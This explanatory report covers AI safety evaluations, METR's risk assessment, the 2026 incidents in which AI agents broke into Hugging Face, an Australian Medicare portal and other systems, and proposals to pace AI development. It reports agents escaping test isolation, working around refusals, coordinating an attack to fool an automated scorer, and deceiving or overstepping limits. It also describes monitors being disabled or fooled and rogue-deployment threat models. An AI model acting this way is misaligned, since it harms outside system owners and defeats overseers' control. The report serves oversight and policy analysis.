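Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude. In many tests, the software passed instructions for using software tools to the OpenAI models as plain text rather than through OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 per cent of all transcripts, and Anthropic attributes these errors almost entirely to its own set-up. The software also failed to carry a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, which could particularly hurt the performance of o3 and o4-mini because they reason at every step.

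An unfamiliar set-up can make a model look safer or worse than it is. In the sabotage test, each model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task while another AI watched. The Claude models succeeded at the harmful task much more often, but mostly because they were better able to work in Anthropic's set-up.

OpenAI's tests had the opposite problem. OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had found by searching for ones that worked against particular OpenAI models. These prompts may miss Claude's weaknesses, which may account for some of its good scores. In a test where the model had to tutor a student without giving away answers, OpenAI left out its "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude lacks. With that layer, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1. Leaving it out made the comparison more direct but less representative of how customers use OpenAI's models.

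OpenAI's staff reviewed the jailbreak results by hand and concluded that the automated grader's mistakes explained most of the small gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. In one case, the grader marked Opus 4 down for giving a landlord lawful advice on screening tenants instead of refusing outright.

The two companies' results could not have been put on one scale, even with flawless scoring. Anthropic's auditor chose which problems to pursue, so Bowman and colleagues treat differences between models as informative and the absolute scores as meaningless. OpenAI mostly reported success rates on fixed sets of questions, and there is no way to convert between these and Anthropic's scores. Each company also found that the other's models refused too much, Anthropic in staged high-stakes situations and OpenAI in a quiz about facts. A single "refusal score" would have combined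 two quite different behaviors.

### What a rival can find out

The strongest argument for having rivals test each other's models is that they test for different things. Bowman and colleagues note that alignment scenarios involve too many choices for any single team to explore. OpenAI found Anthropic's more unusual tests useful for this reason, including those on whistleblowing and on the spiritual language that models sometimes drift into during very long conversations. Both companies also learned about flaws in their own tests.

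Neither company obviously exaggerated its rival's faults. Anthropic reported that o3 was as well aligned as its own models or better, and OpenAI reported that Claude was best at holding to its operator's instructions. The risk that the companies were too lenient deserves more attention. They exchanged results before publication to prevent misunderstandings, and each needed the other's cooperation to test at all. A company that wants to test its rival's models again has a reason to soften its criticism. I see no sign that either company did so, but outsiders could not have detected it.

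The access was also limited in ways that matter for alignment. The testing lasted a few weeks and covered models already on sale, so it could help improve the next versions but came too late to stop a bad release. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, which is often where deception is easiest to see. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.1, so the results covered models that their makers had begun to replace.

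A company can also withdraw permission to test its models. SQ Magazine reports that by the time the results came out, Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over breaches of its terms of service. The testing was already finished, but a similar dispute during a future exchange could cut it short.

### Talks about a second round

OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, who both worked on the exchange, hoped to repeat it with future models and include other developers, according to Dataconomy. In Anthropic's report, however, Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of the company's testing because it takes so much organising. They preferred to publish test materials that anyone could run, and Anthropic has released several. In its own report, OpenAI wanted more standardised testing software before another round, and saw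 a role in that for the American and British government institutes.

On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a new agreement. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes a legally binding contract under which each would test the other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, and neither would keep the other's data. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* adds that the deal excluded unreleased models. It was unclear whether the companies had completed the deal before OpenAI's security incidents that summer. Some outlets described the talks as still under way, so the deal's status is uncertain.

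A contract would improve on the 2025 arrangement, which relied on goodwill, because a company could not withdraw access whenever relations soured. But the reported terms keep the worst limitation, which is that testers get access to a model only after its release. Anthropic, for example, could have tested GPT-6 Astra only after OpenAI had put it on sale. The ban on keeping data protects trade secrets, but depending on its wording, it could also make it hard to rerun an old test and check whether a fault is gone.

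Other plans overlap with this one. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in mid-September that OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google. The three companies also hope to launch a standards authority by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have backed giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

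### METR looks inside four companies

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had already tried something closer to that. In late 2025 it planned regular assessments of the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time (METR, 2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered February and March 2026, and METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May.

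The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' chain of thought, and to non-public information about how their staff used them. This access removes the main weakness of the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only released models.

METR asked whether AI agents could set up a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It treated this rather like a criminal investigation, looking for means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the answers:

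- Means: agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
- Motive: on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
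- Opportunity: the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it was possible to disable or fool it.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

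In assessing motive, METR gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies or to staged demonstrations of misalignment, which made up most of the tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025. It relied more on incidents from real use, some of which the companies had reported to it privately, and on cheating in its own hard tasks. It plotted each incident by how far the agent had overstepped its limits and how hard it had tried to avoid detection. Those two axes are a plausible start for a severity scale, which alignment lacks. Reported incidents are a biased sample, however, because people can only report the ones they notice.

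In the most unusual part of the pilot, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting as a misaligned model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors read a model's reasoning, and they did not have access to the researcher's notes. METR judges that with those notes they would have caught the researcher almost immediately, and that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

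That reassurance depends on models continuing to reason in readable text. METR had good technical reasons to think they did, since the companies' best models could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. It also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible, which is harder for an outsider to check.

Much of the detail remains confidential. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from secureainow that wants Congress to require such assessments, stresses that the companies had no right to approve the final report. Both can be true, because METR kept control of its conclusions while a company could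 keep an embarrassing example out of print. Readers therefore have to take some of METR's judgement on trust, and they cannot fully compare the four companies from the published findings.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. It still depends on their cooperation, because none of the four developers had to take part, and METR would have had no internal models to examine if they had refused.

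### OpenAI's proposal for outside evaluations

Ten days after METR's report, OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which proposes common practices for outside tests of capabilities and safeguards. Its main recommendation is that evaluators state exactly what claim a test is meant to support, because different claims need different set-ups.

Test results depend heavily on the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry when something fails. OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible harness to find the limit of a model's ability. It says evaluators comparing models should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and choose the harnesses in advance, while those testing safeguards should attack as a capable adversary would. The proposal cites British government tests of hacking ability in which a tenfold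 increase in a model's computing budget improved its performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. Reporting only the score at the smaller budget would have badly understated the danger.

OpenAI also wants evaluators to disclose anything that might have distorted a result, including refusals, faulty questions, answers that leaked into the training data, deliberate underperformance, and cheating. Cheating can inflate a result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded the runs in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

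These rules are sensible and would have made the 2025 exchange easier to interpret. But OpenAI, which wrote them, suggests its own open-source coding tool, Codex CLI, as a possible common harness for comparing different companies' coding agents. That could give OpenAI's models the home advantage that Claude had in Anthropic's tests, unless evaluators also ran each model in a harness chosen by its developer.

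The larger gap is that OpenAI, in a footnote, leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. Its advice to push a model as hard as possible suits tests of capability, where one success shows that the model can do the task, but it is harder to apply to misalignment. An evaluator who pushes just as hard for blackmail and gets it learns that the model can be driven to it, but little about how often it would happen in ordinary use. An evaluator who doesn't push at all may miss the behaviour. A common practice for testing alignment would have to specify how much pressure is fair, and neither the Forum nor OpenAI has proposed a figure or a method.

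OpenAI hopes its disclosure rules will contribute to formal standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the rules alongside the Appia Foundation, a body OpenAI helped found under the Linux Foundation. The Appia Foundation will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check.

Another omission is that OpenAI's list of what evaluators should disclose has no separate entry for how the evaluator kept the model contained, though it does include the safeguards on the model. This gap became apparent on 4 August 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had found its models acting beyond the intended boundaries of hacking tests, some of which deliberately use lowered safeguards. When OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed their filters for each other in 2025, the main risk was that a model would write something harmful to a simulated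 user, but an agent with working tools can do harm outside the test.

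## How companies and governments responded when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered other organisations' computer systems without being told to. The owners of those systems and other developers running similar agents needed to know quickly. No common rule set out whom to warn or how soon, so the developers and the governments involved improvised.

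### What the agents did

The largest incident began with a routine test of hacking ability at OpenAI. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, and it relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. The agents escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

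An earlier break-in happened on 18 June, while an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. The agent tried the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent broke in and retrieved files that were not public, though nothing in its task called for hacking. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles, who called the impact "relatively minor". The files included aggregate health statistics, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected more to the agent's conduct, because it had worked around clear refusals.

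Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026). Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a hacking test in May. A Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, calls the Gemini incident the first known case of an AI moving from a controlled test into real systems, though one of Anthropic's breaches may have happened earlier.

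### How long it took to tell anyone

| Incident | When it happened | Developer learned of it | Those affected told | Public told | From incident to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (alert), 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 10 days until OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI and Medicare (Australian dates) | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 97 days |
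| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | | | 30 July | 3 to 4 months from the earliest tests |
| Google and three companies | May | | | September | 3 to 5 months |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that the attacker was its own agents. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and on 20 July the two companies compared their findings. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the credentials that OpenAI had recovered from its agents' files. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July.

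OpenAI had several chances to find out sooner. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests two days later, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the agents were working together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings. That is fair, but part of the problem was that what one team saw did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

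OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the government learned of the breach, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what came next from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed the address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, almost 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline. The agency had still not contacted Australia's AI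 Safety Institute when a minister's aide asked about it by text message on 19 September. The institute and the Prime Minister's office heard about the incident that day.

Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long", and the dates support him. At least 29 days passed between the company's internal record and its email. But the government then knew for another two weeks before the public did. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported the news on the morning of 24 September, Australian time. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security had written that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Governments often delay such announcements until they have fixed the weakness, but this portal had been offline since 15 September.

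In mid-September OpenAI gave itself six business days to publicly disclose incidents that are ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. If the longer period had started when the security team documented the Medicare breach, it would have ended on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI emailed anyone in Australia. The deadlines are of little use unless OpenAI also specifies when the period starts. OpenAI later apologised and announced an Australian task force to guard against further attacks, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports.

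### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI investigated its own agents, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Both reports came out on 26 August, alongside OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models.

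In late July Fortune (2026) described agents that were looking for the answers to their test and may not have considered this cheating. But METR later concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. Keeping answer keys off the internet would therefore not have been enough to prevent the attack. About 700 agents took part, and METR quotes from the reasoning of some that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. METR also points to the test itself. Its designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents that began looking for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible exercises.

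OpenAI set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. Fortune (2026) gives the start as 7 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from then or later. The review did not cover the agents' first exchanges in May, their later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the scope and terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

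There was also so much material that METR had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and METR could not rule out that the reviewers had misled it.

METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. It also admits it was aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In this case it got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but it could not run the main model, which OpenAI had restricted access to, and the investigation's scope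 did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

### What the developers had to report

Disclosing such incidents was largely optional. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose them, although California's law on frontier AI requires reports of some critical incidents. The European Union's AI Act sets reporting deadlines of 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported a separate incident, in which agents hijacked a German wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the deadline. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer.

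Australia did not require AI companies to notify the government of breaches, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to its parliament. Both said they would welcome a law that did, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to legislate in 2027 to make reporting of misaligned behaviour and hacking incidents mandatory, and to create a regulator that can test models and impose significant penalties. It is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI model from causing harm.

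Penalties for a breach can give a company a reason to hide it. To offset this, the Australian plan would give some protection to companies that report a breach promptly, according to Head Topics. The government has not decided how many days companies will have to report.

### Why policies neglect the response

Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam described this weakness in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), before any of these incidents became public. Mengesha accepts that prevention deserves priority, but notes that even prevention that works 99 per cent of the time leaves some failures. The companies' safety frameworks mostly govern a company's own decisions, such as whether to release a model. They contain little about how developers, cloud providers and governments should act together after a failure, so these parties would be having their most important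 conversations for the first time during a crisis.

Mengesha attributes the neglect to incentives. A developer that keeps staff on standby, narrows a release or commits itself to public triggers bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit of a more resilient system. Each developer therefore does better by leaving the work to others. Vague plans also preserve a company's bargaining power with regulators and rivals. Precise triggers can misfire, and too many false alarms damage a company's credibility.

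Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a catastrophe. When players did not know the exact threshold for catastrophe, contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha's explanation is that each player expected the others to hold back.

Mengesha proposes three remedies, all borrowed from older fields:

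- Precommitment is a promise, made in advance, to take a particular step if a particular thing happens. The International Health Regulations, for example, oblige countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time.
- Shared protocols let different organisations interpret an event in the same way. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so nobody has to negotiate the meaning of "serious" during an emergency.
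- Standing venues are permanent channels through which people already know whom to call. In the United States, designated agencies run them for the owners of critical infrastructure, and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could become one between governments.

A Scenario Response Registry would combine the three. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Reviewers would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company with a good plan might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and a company that failed to act when its own conditions were met could forfeit a bond. Mengesha considers a global system unrealistic for now,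 but thinks a few willing participants could start with regular exercises.

### How well the argument fits the dates

The Medicare case fits it closely. OpenAI had no deadline and no agreed contact, so it sent its warning to an inbox for the public. It reported a "security vulnerability", and the agency rated the incident low-impact. Neither label showed that an AI agent had broken into a government system after being refused access. An agreed contact and a common severity scale could have cut most of the nine days the warning took to reach the Prime Minister's office.

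The dates also give some support to the explanation from incentives. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, but Hugging Face was already investigating and had found traces of OpenAI's systems. Nobody in Australia had noticed the Medicare breach, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to report it. Two cases are weak evidence, and a search through billions of runs may have left OpenAI with many incidents to verify at once. Still, a developer that reports a breach nobody else has noticed embarrasses itself, and other developers can learn from the report without sharing the embarrassment. That would also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed a reporting law, since requiring every developer to report removes the disadvantage of going first.

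Most of the delay, however, came from detection, which took up to 54 of the 83 days before Australia heard from OpenAI and 8 of the 9 days in the Hugging Face case. A promise to notify others cannot speed up detection, which depends mainly on how well a developer monitors its own agents. With a standing venue, Hugging Face could have circulated its evidence to the large developers in confidence on 16 July, and OpenAI might have recognised its own systems a few days earlier.

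Warnings between developers might have helped more. If Google knew by June what Gemini had done in May, it could have told OpenAI, whose on-call staff might then have taken the 27 June alert more seriously. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but its members share such warnings only if they choose to.

The registry would also depend on someone anticipating the right scenarios. Mengesha's examples include a model that copies itself out of a company's control and agents that commit crimes on a large scale. An agent that breaks into a website while looking up health spending might not have been on the list, and a plan triggered by serious harm would not have applied to a breach that the government called minor. A trigger based on conduct, such as any unauthorised entry into an outside system, would have covered it.

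Mengesha concedes that scenario lists can be too narrow and that companies may file plans they have no intention or ability to carry out. In the case of the 27 June alert, OpenAI's monitoring tool worked and its on-call staff correctly traced the activity to the hacking test, but they decided to let it run. A filed plan would have changed the outcome only if it had required them to stop it.

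## The calls to slow development together

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the blogger Simon Willison put the number at 1,324 a few days later.

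The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI systems to build better ones. In its extreme form, recursive self-improvement, models design and train their successors without humans. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories think their companies are close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people learn to understand and control them. The signatories want the means to slow down because every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

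The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Notebookcheck also lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it as companies.

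Some signatories added comments that show how little they agree on. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would rather have the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, although the request he signed is addressed to Washington. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, takes the statement mainly as evidence that many employees expect research to accelerate soon and are terrified of the result. The statement does support that reading, although its signatories are self-selected.

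### Amodei's three steps

Within six weeks, some of the signatories were asking for an actual slowdown. According to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026), Pachocki called for an industry-wide slowdown on 6 September, the same day OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 11 September that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff he was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers. Amodei set out a plan the next day in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

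Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), though he doesn't present this as a measured forecast.

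He says he did not support the calls for a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. By "pacing" he means continuing to train models, but taking enough time to align and safeguard each one and letting outsiders confirm the work.

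His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives a team from outside the company ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and helps to assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models.
- Democratic coordination: developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law makes some of this difficult without government support.
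- Global coordination: the United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main concern, because companies that use a model to build the next one do so before releasing it, and could continue without releasing it at all.

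### What the companies had carried out by December

Only embedded evaluation had clearly begun, and only in part. Amodei took the idea from banking, where some supervisors work alongside the employees of the banks they oversee. Outside testers learn how a finished model behaves in a test, but an evaluator who spends months with the staff can also see what the company rewarded in training and which alarms it dismissed. At OpenAI, an embedded evaluator might have questioned the decision to let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June.

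Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture appears not to meet. Anthropic concedes that standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own money.

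On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms of Apollo's agreement. Under it, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not draw out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. They will see unreleased models, saved versions from partway through training, training data and behaviour that monitors have flagged.

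Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers will know where information is missing.

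Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. A four-month project with agreed questions is narrower than the ongoing access Amodei described. Writing about both companies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi attributes the limited access to intellectual property, which developers want to protect even when they have nothing else to hide.

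Coordination among developers in democratic countries was still at the proposal stage. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that in mid-October Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and it stresses how hard it would be to get every developer to agree. A planned standards authority might eventually settle some of this. Global coordination had produced an incident hotline between Washington and Beijing but no limit on the pace of development.

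### Three ways to set a limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed principles for American legislation. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The authorities could block training or release if a model fell short of the safety standards for its capability level.

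The most novel principle is a waiting period. After a large advance in capability, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which its staff may not use a model that advances the frontier for research to make future models more capable until 14 days after its training ends. They may use it for safety and security research once they judge it safe to run internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait gives people time to study the model before developers use it to build another. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its 14-day wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

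OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. The proposal calls for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Society could raise these limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

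OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next word or word fragment equals that of a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, even though the data are commercially sensitive. Figures from different companies are comparable only if the companies use the same text and correct for the different ways their models divide it up. Perplexity measures only capability, so a misaligned model could score as well as an aligned one.

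The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, would prefer to limit risk directly. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of requiring each company to incur less than a 1 per cent existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. A company that used its full allowance every month would still run a risk of about 11 per cent over a year. The larger problem is that nobody can yet measure such a risk to within a percentage point. A waiting period is much cruder, but anyone with access to the company's records can verify it by counting the days.

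### Why one developer hesitates to slow down alone

A simple game shows the difficulty. Two developers, A and B, each choose to pace or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means a better outcome for that developer, counting both profit and safety.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

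If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced.

Now suppose that inspectors detect racing with probability p and a developer they catch incurs a penalty F, so the expected penalty is pF. Against a rival that paces, racing is worth 4 − pF and pacing is worth 3. Against a rival that races, racing is worth 1 − pF and pacing is worth 0. In both cases, pacing is the better choice once pF exceeds 1. If inspectors detect half of all breaches, the penalty must be greater than 2; if they detect one in ten, it must be greater than 10. Embedded evaluators raise p, but F is currently mostly bad publicity.

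If racing alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because a developer that rushes ahead is likely to lose control of its own model, A now does best by pacing if B paces, though it still does best by racing if B races. If A thinks B will pace with probability q, pacing is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2.5q + (1 − q), so pacing is better when q exceeds two-thirds. Developers in this position can reach agreement without any penalty if each has good evidence that the other will pace. A weak penalty that takes an average of 0.4 off the value of racing would not change the best choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it lowers the confidence A needs in B from 67 to 40 per cent.

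Real developers also make this choice repeatedly. Suppose they repeat the original game, and each responds to a rival's racing by racing in every later round. A developer that raced first would gain 1 immediately and lose 2 in each round after that. Pacing is then worthwhile as long as each round matters at least a third as much as the one before. Recursive self-improvement undermines this incentive, because a developer that expects today's lead to decide the whole contest has little reason to fear later retaliation.

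The people involved describe the race in different ways, though none of them quantifies it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a dilemma in which no company can risk slowing down alone. Amodei seems to share this view when UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him arguing that only law can secure widespread compliance. But he also believes in a "race to the top", in which good practices attract recruits and customers and rivals then copy them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. If this works, it makes pacing development more profitable without imposing a penalty.

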